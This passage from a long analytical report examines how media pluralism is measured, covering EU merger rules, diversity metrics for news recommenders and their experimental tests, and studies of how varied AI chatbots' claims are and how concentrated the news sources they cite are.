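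Ofcom has also studied uptake, and found in 2022 that people who got their news mainly from social media were less likely to identify important facts correctly, were more polarised and trusted institutions less than people who used traditional media. A companion study in 2025 found the opposite pattern for users of public service news. Both results are also associations. Few regulators study what people know, even though a country's ability to correct its errors depends more on that than on the number of companies with broadcasting licences.

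### The European Media Freedom Act

Most of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) has applied across the EU since August 2025, and it makes some of this measurement compulsory. Article 6 requires news organisations to disclose who owns them. Article 22 requires each member state to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. Assessors must consider a merger's likely effect on public opinion and on the range of media available, including online. They must also consider whether the companies could survive without the deal and how they would protect their editors' independence. Article 26 requires the European Commission to arrange independent monitoring of media markets every year, including their concentration in each member state.

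The Act doesn't prescribe an index or set a threshold. Article 22 is therefore closer to the FCC's new approach to national television than to the Diversity Index, although its purpose is nearly the opposite, since it adds a test for mergers and the FCC has removed a limit. Officials can consider whether a small newspaper would close without a buyer, and they can look at what a website publishes before counting it as a separate voice. The FCC's formula couldn't account for either in 2003. However, two countries could assess the same kind of merger and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error that a court could identify.

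The Act has already affected how researchers measure pluralism. For its 2025 edition, the Media Pluralism Monitor changed or supplemented 40 of its 200 questions, largely to match the EMFA and other new European laws. This made the questions more relevant but the scores harder to compare with those of earlier years. A change of a few points between 2024 and 2025 may reflect only the new questionnaire. Frequent revisions, even when they improve the measure, make it harder to detect a slow loss of diversity over a decade.

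Countries have applied the rules gradually. In June 2025 Denmark passed a law that allows its culture minister to issue rules on ownership transparency and on the assessment of media mergers, possibly including a media plurality test. The law took effect on 1 July 2025 and made the Radio and Television Board the supervisor. The detailed rules have yet to be issued, and the CMPF's 2026 report described the work as being at an early stage. If Denmark introduces a plurality test, its officials will have to decide how to weigh DR against a local newspaper, the kind of comparison that the FCC failed to make successfully.

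## Can a recommender's diversity be measured?

Danish officials would learn little about what any one Dane reads even from a good plurality test, because a news site's recommender may pick different articles for each visitor. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, uses the BBC to illustrate why news organisations want recommenders. The BBC publishes about 200 items a day, and spending a minute on each would take more than three hours.

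A recommender starts with a pool of articles, estimates how likely a reader is to want each one, and shows the few with the highest estimates. It can look for articles that resemble what the reader has opened before, or for articles that people with similar habits have opened, and many systems do both. Either way, readers tend to get more of what they already like. Small technical choices also affect what readers see. When Vrijenhoek trained several standard recommenders on the same public news data, one favoured sport, while another almost always put an article on food or recipes in its top three.

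### One reader's list and everyone's lists

The most common measure of a recommender's diversity is intra-list distance (ILD), the average distance between pairs of items in one list. For a list of k items,

ILD = Σ d(i, j) / (k(k − 1)/2), summed over every pair of different items i and j

Researchers usually compute the distance d between two articles by comparing their words or topics. When every item has an equal share, ILD equals Stirling's D multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the list. Some researchers report intra-list similarity instead, which falls as ILD rises.

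ILD describes what one person sees. To describe how a recommender treats the whole pool, researchers use coverage, the percentage of items that reach at least one user, or the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), summed over all i and j

Here xᵢ is the number of users who get item i, n is the number of items, and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. G is 0 when every item reaches the same number of users and close to 1 when one item out of many gets all the recommendations.

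These measures can give opposite results. Suppose a site has eight articles about a rail strike, four for it and four against, and shows four of them to each of 100 readers. If everyone gets the same two articles from each side, coverage is 50% and the Gini coefficient is 0.5. If half the readers get all the articles for the strike and the other half get all the articles against it, each article reaches 50 readers. Coverage rises to 100% and the Gini coefficient falls to 0, the best possible scores, but no reader sees both sides. ILD, however, falls from 0.67 to 0 if the distance is 1 between opposing articles and 0 between articles on the same side.

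Coverage and the Gini coefficient are still useful for checking whether an unpopular article can reach readers at all, but neither is evidence that any particular person sees a variety of views.

### What a high score selects

ILD looks harmless until somebody tries to maximise it. Place four articles about nuclear power on a scale from 0 (close every reactor) to 1 (build as many as possible), at positions a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. The six distances between them add up to

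3(d − a) + (c − b)

This is largest when the outer two articles are at the ends of the scale and the middle two are as far apart as possible, with one at 0 and the other at 1. Two articles at each end have an ILD of 4/6, or 0.67, even though the list includes no intermediate positions. Four evenly spaced articles cover both extremes and two intermediate positions, but their ILD is only 0.56.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that a list with the highest possible intra-list distance (ILD) can contain exact duplicates, then checked whether this happens with real data. They used ratings of about 3,000 films and reviews of 720 magazine subscriptions sold on Amazon. They measured distance between items in two ways, by who had rated or reviewed them and by their genres or product categories. They then built lists of up to 128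 items by repeatedly adding the item that raised ILD the most.

The study used dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items in a list, to detect near-duplicates. On average, lists built for ILD reached only 15% to 42% of the dispersion of lists built for dispersion. When the program compared films by genre, the list built for ILD included two films with the same set of genres by the time it had 23 films. Lists built for dispersion reached 94% to 98% of the ILD of lists built for ILD, so avoiding near-duplicates reduced the average distance only slightly.

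The experiments also show that a high ILD can mean little. When distance was based on product categories, a random selection of magazines scored 97% as high as a selection built to maximise ILD. A publisher could therefore recommend magazines at random and truthfully report a score within 3% of the best.

Dispersion has its own weakness. It falls to zero as soon as two items are identical, however varied the rest of the list is, which makes it useless for comparing long lists. As an alternative, Ohsaka and Togashi propose Gaussian ILD, which replaces each distance d by

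√(2 − 2e^(−d²/2σ²))

This quantity rises quickly at first and then levels off at about 1.41. Separating two duplicates therefore adds much more than moving two distant articles further apart, which adds almost nothing. The parameter σ sets how soon the quantity levels off. With σ = 0.3, the four evenly spaced articles on nuclear power score 1.17 and the two pairs of duplicates score 0.94, so the order reverses. A very large σ gives the same ranking as ILD, and a very small σ gives the same ranking as dispersion.

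In Ohsaka and Togashi's tests, Gaussian ILD produced lists that were spread out and free of near-duplicates. But it is a tool for building lists, and they warn against using it to compare the diversity of lists, partly because their method recalculates σ for each one. They leave a better measure for future work.

### Can readers tell?

Even a measure without this flaw would depend on how it calculates the distance between items, and those distances may not match how different the items seem to readers. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) builds on an earlier test in which Jesse and colleagues showed more than 500 people short lists of films or recipes and asked how diverse each list seemed. The calculated similarity of a list tracked people's impressions only when it was based on the right data, which differed between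 films and recipes. For films, patterns in users' ratings worked and genres did not. For recipes, ratings did not work, but a comparison of ingredients and cooking instructions did.

Verachtert and colleagues tried this on the Dutch news site NU.nl. For two weeks in January 2025, they randomly split its users into four groups. One group got ordinary personalised recommendations. For another, the recommender took articles from each topic in turn. For the remaining two, it started with twice as many articles as it needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest. One of these two versions measured similarity using BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and the other used the texts' distinctive words.

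| Method | Average similarity within a list | Most common number of topics in the top five | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Each topic in turn | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removal by BERT similarity | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |
| Removal by distinctive words | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |

Taking topics in turn more than doubled the usual number of topics but hardly reduced similarity. The researchers point out that the general, sports and culture sections might all carry an article about the same celebrity. Removing articles that BERT rated as similar cut average similarity by 37%, but BERT also supplied the similarity scores, so this method had an advantage on that measure. Its higher click rate is better evidence that it was useful. That result also contradicts the common assumption that diversity always reduces clicks, at least on a site where the alternative was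 often another football article.

In March 2025 the researchers asked users of a personalised page whether its list offered "a rich variety". The average answer was 3.48 out of 5 with BERT diversification and 3.67 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the survey showed no sign of the large improvement that the similarity scores would suggest. Users found the diversified lists more relevant (3.69 against 3.38). The survey is much weaker evidence than the click experiment, because everyone got the diversified version one week and the ordinary version the next, and fewer than 2% of those invited responded. Two of the three researchers work for DPG Media, NU.nl's publisher.

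Readers' impressions shouldn't be treated as the correct answer, though. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users of an ordinary news recommender agreed that it had shown them diverse political perspectives. When the researchers showed them the actual political mix of their articles and asked again, agreement dropped substantially. Readers can't see what the recommender left out, even if they can judge whether a list seems repetitive.

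### Four ideas of what news is for

Neither intra-list diversity (ILD) nor a reader's impression of diversity is tied to a reason for wanting it. Pairing an article about gardening with one about football can raise ILD as much as pairing two opposing views on a war. Researchers who find this unsatisfactory assess normative diversity, which is how well recommendations fit a stated view of what news should do for a democracy.

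*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) starts from four such views, which the legal scholar Natali Helberger had applied to recommenders. In the liberal model, people can be trusted to know what they need, so a feed of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if they chose it freely. In the participatory model, citizens have a part to play in public life, and a recommender should make sure they all hear about the main issues and the prevailing opinions. In the deliberative model, people should weigh opposing arguments, presented calmly and given equal space. Supporters of the critical model reply that calm debate tends to hide inequality, and they would give priority to marginalised people, including those who express anger.

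The paper proposes five measures to tell these apart. Calibration compares the topics or difficulty of a list with those of the reader's past choices. Fragmentation measures how much the news stories shown to different users differ. Activation measures the strength of emotion in the articles. Representation measures which opinions appear and in what proportions. Alternative voices measures whether the people mentioned belong to minorities. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each model requires. A dash means that the model has no particular requirement.

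| | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: distance from the reader's usual topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration: distance from the reader's usual difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion to coverage | Equal | Inverse to coverage |
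| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

No recommender could do well under every model of democracy. Liberals favour high fragmentation because they want readers to pursue their own interests, while participatory democrats favour low fragmentation because they want readers to know about the same events. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to each news organisation.

The measures are cruder than the theories behind them. For alternative voices, the 2020 formula is

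(q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻)

where q⁺ and p⁺ count mentions of minority people in the recommendations and in the pool, and q⁻ and p⁻ count mentions of everyone else. If the pool has 100 mentions of minority people and 900 of others, and a list has 2 and 9, the score is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so minorities appear twice as often as one would expect. But an article in which a politician attacks refugees counts as much as one in which refugees speak for themselves. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that nobody has a reliable and unobjectionable way of detecting from a text who belongs to a minority.

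Activation has a similar problem. Software scores each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the measure ignores the sign, so a delighted report about a royal wedding can count as much as a furious one about a famine. Measuring representation requires software to recognise opinions, which is hard even for people, so researchers often count mentions of political parties instead.

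### Comparing a list with a reference

*RADio* puts all five measures into one form. Each measure takes a property of the articles, such as the opinion they express, and compares its distribution in the recommended list with a reference distribution, such as the mix of opinions in the whole pool. Articles near the top of the list get more weight, because people are more likely to see them.

The 2020 paper had mostly compared distributions with a formula called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become enormous when an opinion is almost absent from a list. *RADio* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average:

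JS = ½ Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/M(x)), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the reference and Q is the weighted list. The result is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

A small example shows how much depends on P. Suppose 80% of a newspaper's articles about a proposed sugar tax support it and 20% oppose it, and the recommender shows each reader five of them. Each article's weight is 1 divided by its position, so the first article counts five times as much as the last. In list A, only the second article opposes the tax, so opposition gets 22% of the weight. In list B, the first and last articles oppose it, so opposition gets 53%.

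| Reference distribution (for/against) | Model | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to coverage (80/20) | Participatory | 0.0004 | 0.085 |
| Equal (50/50) | Deliberative | 0.063 | 0.0005 |
| Inverse to coverage (20/80) | Critical | 0.260 | 0.062 |

List A is almost perfect by the participatory standard and poor by the critical one. List B is almost perfect by the deliberative standard, but by the participatory standard it gives opponents of the tax far too much attention. The order of the same five articles also matters. If the opposing article in list A drops from second place to fifth, its weight falls from 22% to 9% and the divergence from the 80/20 reference rises from 0.0004 to 0.019.

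A high score therefore isn't good or bad in itself. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which applies *RADio* to the way news stories are framed, also notes this. A reader can't interpret the score without knowing the reference.

Each reference also misses something. The proportional one usually comes from the newspaper's own pool of articles, so it lacks whatever the newsroom left out. If a third of the country opposes the tax, a recommender that reproduces the 80/20 split still underrepresents them. A measure of viewpoint diversity ought to detect the slow loss of a viewpoint, but if opposition shrinks from 20% of the articles to 5% and then to nothing over ten years, a recommender that follows the pool keeps a divergence of zero the whole time.

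An equal reference would detect the loss of an opinion, but only if somebody keeps that opinion on the list of categories. On a two-sided question, it also gives half the space to each listed claim, however weak the evidence for it. The inverse reference goes further and assigns 99% of the recommendations to a position with 1% of the coverage. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that a critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories, but the formula can't distinguish a neglected truth from a well-refuted falsehood, so an editor has to do that before the calculation starts.

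*RADio* also sorts opinions into separate categories, so it measures variety and balance but not disparity. Replacing a mild critic of the tax with a fierce one does not change the result if both are categorized as "against".

### Recent applications

Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) built *D-RDW*, a recommender that lets editors set the reference themselves. It links each reader to the articles they have clicked on, then takes random walks along the links, from a reader to an article, to another person who clicked on it, then to another article that person read. The articles it reaches are the candidates, and it picks 20 that meet the editors' targets. In the researchers' test, 15% of the articles had to mention only parties that govern or support the government, 15% only opposition parties, 15% both, 15% independent or foreign parties, and 40% no party. They also set targets for positive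 and negative tone.

They tested it on click records from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, and it met the targets exactly. Conventional recommenders also met them exactly after the researchers reordered their output with a method that used the same targets, but the random walks needed far less energy to set up. One of the other reordering methods produced a higher ILD for party mentions than the target mix did (0.81 against 0.79), so choosing the list with the higher ILD would have meant choosing one further from what the editors asked for. But the targets cover only mentions of parties, so an article that ridicules the opposition still counts towards the opposition's 15%.

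Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, tried to capture viewpoints more closely by using frames, the angles from which journalists tell a story. An article about immigration might treat it as a matter of crime, economics or fairness. Software assigned each article one of 15 frames, and the recommender then favoured articles with frames the reader hadn't seen much of.

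With the strongest setting, readers of a Brazilian news site would have got an average of 1.8 frames that were new to them. That setting also made the recommender much less accurate, as the chance that it ranked an article the reader clicked above one they didn't fell from 78% to 67%. Readers of *Ekstra Bladet* would have got only 0.2 new frames, since most had already met nearly 12 of the 15. The lists for *Ekstra Bladet* diverged most from the overall mix of frames when the researchers set the recommender to favour familiar frames instead of new ones. Dattawad and colleagues warn that whether higher divergence is desirable depends on the goal, and here it would have been a poor sign of novelty.

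The frame labels are doubtful. The software identified the right frame in 67% of American test articles but only 53% of Portuguese-language ones. It found a political frame in fewer than 1% of the articles in either collection, although the researchers had chosen both for their large amount of hard news. It also assigned the morality frame to a third of the tabloid's articles. Part of the measured diversity may therefore come from classification errors.

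Better data would help test measures of diversity. Vrijenhoek's thesis examines the four public datasets most used in news recommendation research and finds that all come from commercial outlets and cover short periods, none of which includes the weeks around a national election. Measures of political diversity have therefore had little testing when they matter most. The thesis also reduces the design of a measure to deciding which property to measure, what to compare it with, and whether the difference should be large or small. In four workshops at *Ekstra Bladet*, Vrijenhoek had technical, editorial and business staff make these decisions together. Normally the technical team designs a recommender alone, and editors see it once it is well under way.

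### What people read and learn

Most of these tests were offline, meaning the researchers calculated what a recommender would have shown to people who had already done their reading. Researchers can find out whether diverse recommendations change what people read or know only by showing those recommendations to real readers.

For *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, Lischka, Heitz and colleagues gave volunteers a news app during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. The app showed 65 of them political news as published, and for the other 78 it gave priority to news about small parties. People in the second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups also differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences. They voted for the Social Democrats at different rates, but the researchers found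 that people's party preferences explained this and the version of the app did not.

In an abstract with the same title, Meyer, Kunert and Lischka conclude that such recommenders can increase knowledge about minority parties but "do not change voting behavior". The experiment was too small to support the claim about voting. With groups of 65 and 78, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages can be as large as 16 points, and a much smaller effect could decide an election. The volunteers also included unusually many small-party supporters, who may have been keener than most to read about small parties.

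People don't always welcome opposing views. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) describes a live test in which some users got opinion pieces chosen for their range of viewpoints. They were as likely as other users to finish the recommended pieces and to mark them as favourites, but their click rate per set of recommendations was 6.5% lower. In another study the paper cites, about two-thirds of 15 people chose an ordinary recommendation over a diverse one. NU.nl's higher click rate is consistent with this, because its recommender varied article content in general and didn't seek out disagreement.

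Mattis and colleagues directly tested two of Vrijenhoek's measures by varying activation and alternative voices in an experimental news app. About 700 people in the Netherlands used the app to read about a proposed transgender law before voting on it. According to conference notes on snurb.info, the effects were very limited, and the changes may have made the articles seem slightly worse. One session on one topic is a weak test of theories about how citizens develop over years, but the result doesn't support the idea that better scores on these measures soon make citizens better informed or more active.

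The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, changed users' feeds but did not aim to make them more diverse. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that switching between personalised and chronological feeds for three months had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds didn't affect polarisation either, but it noticeably reduced political knowledge, a harm that researchers would have missed if they had measured only attitudes.

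## Do AI systems narrow the claims and sources people meet?

A recommender picks from existing articles, so researchers can compare its lists with everything it could have shown. They can't do this with a chatbot, which writes a new text for each question, so they instead count the claims that AI systems make and the websites those systems cite.

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 1% of people call them their main source. AI summaries in search engines reach many more people, including those who never asked for one. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,000 real searches on Google. For 51.5% of them, Google put an AI Overview, its machine-written summary, above the ordinary results.

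### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues measure the range of claims a model makes about a topic, such as the Berlin Wall. They first generate answers by inserting the topic into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about". The templates vary in wording because users ask in different ways, and the same 200 are used for every topic and model.

Next, a second language model splits each answer into individual claims, three sentences at a time. The researchers tried three sets of instructions and chose the one that produced the most faithful claims, with an average rating of 4.69 out of 5, because they preferred missing some real claims to counting inaccurate ones. The chosen set missed 0.25 claims per passage, compared with 0.06 for the most thorough set.

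The third step groups claims with the same meaning, using the mutual entailment test described earlier. To save computing time, the program compares each claim only with the six most similar ones. Grouping by similarity alone would be faster, but it can group contradictory claims together. For example, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its denial have a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 on a widely used measure.

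The sizes of the groups then give an effective number of claims, the exponential of their entropy.

Before comparing models, Wright and colleagues make the samples equally complete rather than equally large. Suppose model A can make 100 different claims about the Wall and model B can make 1,000, and each model makes all its claims equally often. B is ten times as diverse, but a random sample of 200 claims from each would contain about 87 different claims from A and 181 from B. B would look only twice as diverse because the samples would include about 87% of the claims A can make but only 18% of those B can make.

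Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and Wright and colleagues borrow their solution. It starts from a sample's coverage, the probability that the next claim drawn is one the sample already contains. The estimate is

V = 1 − (f₁/n) · [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. The part in square brackets is usually close to 1, so coverage is roughly 1 minus the fraction of claims that appear only once. About 164 of B's 200 claims would appear only once, for a coverage of 18%. A would have about 27 such claims, for a coverage of 87%.

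The researchers then discard claims at random until every model's coverage matches that of the least complete sample. A reaches 18% coverage with 20 claims, about 18 of them different. B still has 181 different claims, so the comparison now gives the correct ratio of ten to one.

### Models improved, but search did better

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and August 2025. Each model answered both from memory and with retrieval, where the program added relevant passages from Google's top 20 results to the request. The 155 topics included general ones, such as free speech, and people and events from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million answers containing 70 million claims. For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic.

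Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, more than five times the figure for GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. Web search scored 3,110, about 19% more than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were usually less complete than the models' and the researchers didn't correct for this.

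The researchers call forty pages from one search a weak baseline because a determined person could easily find more, but hardly anyone reads forty pages on a topic like the Berlin Wall. The pages also contained more text in total than the models' answers. They averaged 12,836 tokens (the word fragments that models process) each, while the researchers capped each of the 200 answers at 2,100. The result therefore concerns what the public as a whole could find through search or through a model. It doesn't establish that a person who reads two web pages meets more claims than one who reads two chatbot answers.

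Retrieval raised the effective number of claims by about 650, from 940 for models without retrieval. The number fell as model size increased, from about 1,130 for small models to 910 for medium-sized ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so give similar answers to different requests.

Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes. The measure counts both true and false claims, so a model that gives five different dates for the same battle gets credit for five claims. The researchers didn't check the claims for accuracy, and they say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy. A higher score is good for epistemic health only if the extra claims are mostly true, or at least worth considering.

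Retrieval helped more with US topics than with topics from many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. They also compared the models' claims about eight other countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones more for none. But the researchers asked all the questions in English, so a Korean speaker who asks about Korean history in Korean may get a different mix of claims.

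The study didn't test any model released after GPT-5. A newer model would overtake search with a gain a quarter as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the ranking may already be out of date.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found more cause for concern, because models often gave similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then calculated the average similarity between pairs of answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

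Answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth. People who consult several chatbots to get different opinions may therefore get similar answers.

Jiang and colleagues repeated identical requests, many of them creative, and compared whole answers, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording of requests for information and compared individual claims. A model could therefore write fifty essays on the Berlin Wall that sound similar but each mention different facts.

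To check how much the choice of measure matters, Wright and colleagues applied the Hivemind method, with a different similarity program, to the answers from their own study. Most of the improvement over time disappeared, except for GPT-5 and an early Gemma model. The effects of retrieval and model size also disappeared. Search results were still more diverse than the models' answers. The two studies' findings on progress therefore differ at least partly because they used different measures.

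A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs across up to 50 requests was 0.70 to 0.72, largely because answers to the same request share a topic and language and tend to have a similar length and style.

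Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some similarity therefore remains after the correction, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 90% of 2,150 answers from the original study and in 80.5% of 750 answers that they collected from 15 newer models. For the newer models, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when the count included answers that offered several metaphors, and 1.9 when it included only answers that committed to one. The first figure might matter to a user who wants ideas to choose from, and the second to a teacher who receives thirty AI-written poems.

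Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so may be reproducing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them. If this problem spreads, researchers may struggle to establish how varied people's answers are without AI.

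Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether better requests produce more varied answers. Telling a model to act as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one measure of the answers' spread. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the extra spread may have come from varied phrasing.

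### Which outlets AI tools cite

AI tools that cite their sources also influence which publishers people hear about. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four tools in late 2025 and collected more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet. Google's Gemini chatbot never used the BBC either, but Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of their answers.

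These differences partly reflect contracts and technical settings. *The Guardian* has a licensing deal with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its work. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, *The New York Times* and the BBC, that often appeared in Google's search results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's answers. All had blocked the crawler that controls whether Gemini may use a site. A concentration index doesn't show whether a publisher is missing because the model didn't select it or because the publisher opted out, and a regulator would need different remedies for the two.

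Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that the top outlet's share of each tool's news links averages 34% and reaches 41% for the BBC in AI Overviews. The BBC's share alone adds 41², or 1,681 points, to the HHI.

Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the HHI for each of four AI tools from its ten most-cited news brands. All four were far more concentrated than any way of reaching online news in the UK in 2017, including direct visits, search engines and social media. Nielsen points out that the comparison isn't like for like, because the 2017 figures mostly come from tracking what people read, whereas the AI figures come from questions that another AI model wrote for the test. Search may also have changed since 2017.

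Calculating a separate HHI for each tool can also make the public's news look more concentrated than it is overall. If AI Overviews and Gemini supplied equal numbers of links, the BBC's combined share would be 20.5%, and its contribution to the HHI would fall from 1,681 points to 420. Someone who uses only one tool would still get that tool's narrower mix of sources.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) made a larger comparison, using current traffic to news sites in 77 countries and citations of those sites by five AI systems. In the median country, the estimated HHI, a measure of concentration, was between 1.23 and 2.08 times as high for citations as for visits, depending on the system. Grouping sites by owner lowered these ratios to between 1.11 and 1.79.

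Popularity only partly explains which outlets the systems cited. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets also had a correlation of 0.65 with one another, above the 0.26 expected from their shared link with popularity, so they may leave out some of the same outlets.

Carragher acknowledges that some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI answers cite few sources. If a search engine lists the same ten news sites for every question, and a chatbot uses the same ranking but cites only the first three, the HHI is 1,000 for the search engine and 3,333 for the chatbot. The difference still affects readers, but a developer could fix it by making the chatbot cite more sources.

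Carragher also estimated that concentration by owner would rise by 33% if all US search traffic went to news sites in proportion to their citations in AI Overviews. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised it by about 10%. Nobody has shown that traffic will follow citations this closely. But even a third of the estimated increase would match the effect of a large merger, and media regulators have no procedure for reviewing it.

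When people asked AI systems questions in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's news sites went to state-controlled outlets, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Answers in English may neglect local knowledge, as Wright and colleagues found, but asking in the local language can bring in more state-controlled media.

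These studies differ on which tool is most concentrated. The table adds results from *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which covers websites of all kinds and uses the Gini coefficient. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Tool | Top outlet's share of news links (IPPR) | HHI of news citations divided by HHI of visits (Carragher) | Gini coefficient of all cited sites (*Synthetic Sources?*) |
|---|---|---|---|
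| ChatGPT | 27% | 1.35 | 0.648 |
| Gemini | 37% | 2.08 | 0.595 |
| Google AI Overviews | 41% | 1.57 | – |
| Perplexity | 31% | – | 0.563 |
| Microsoft Copilot | – | 1.60 | 0.492 |

ChatGPT is the least concentrated tool in the first column and the most concentrated in the last. The two columns cover different questions and types of website, but the formulas can also give opposite results on the same data. Suppose a tool cites ten sites ten times each, then also cites 90 other sites once each. The HHI falls from 1,000 to about 300, which indicates more diversity, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.43, which indicates more inequality. Both results are correct, but a reader who wants to find small publishers should welcome the change.

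### AI search and ordinary search

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results, using about 11,000 queries and simulating searches from 243 countries. They measured the variety of each by the average distance between its parts, the same calculation as ILD. AI Overviews were less varied for every type of topic, from health to shopping.

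But for an AI Overview the parts were the sentences or bullet points of one answer, while for ordinary search they were the snippets of text under each link. Sentences in one answer tend to share vocabulary, so a paragraph that explains the case for and against a sugar tax could score lower than ten snippets that all support the tax but come from a dentist, a newspaper and various charities. The result is consistent with AI search giving people one voice instead of several, but it doesn't establish that people meet fewer positions.

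Grossman and colleagues provide more direct evidence of the positions AI systems take. They searched Google for 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. Of the AI Overviews that appeared, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some gave the other side further down, but many readers may not have read that far. Ordinary search results can also lean one way, but they don't open with Google's own answer.

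Studies disagree about whether AI systems link to less popular websites more or less often than ordinary search does. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked less often than ordinary search to sites outside the million most popular. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary search favoured popular sites more. Its top result came from one of the thousand most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that ordinary search used more popular sites. In that study, 89% of the sites used by ordinary search were in the top million, compared with 81% to 86% for AI systems.

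The studies used different queries, places and popularity rankings. In Aral and colleagues' supplement, 23.3% of the sites in AI Overviews were outside the top million, compared with 21.2% for ordinary search, which is the opposite of their main finding. The main finding averages the shares for each query and country, so the discrepancy may come from how the researchers weighted the data. There isn't yet good reason to think AI search directs people away from small sites in general.

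It's also unclear whether AI answers cite fewer sources than ordinary search results list. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found an average of 4.3 links in AI answers and 10.3 in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found about nine each in AI Overviews and ordinary results, but Google shows only the first three sources of an AI Overview unless the user clicks for more.

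AI search uses different sources from ordinary search. On average, 18% of the sources that appeared in either an AI Overview or the ordinary results for a query appeared in both. Low overlap isn't necessarily bad, since the ordinary results of Google and Bing overlapped even less on a related measure. Readers have access to more sources than before if they read both the AI Overview and the ordinary results, but only to a different set if they stop at the overview.

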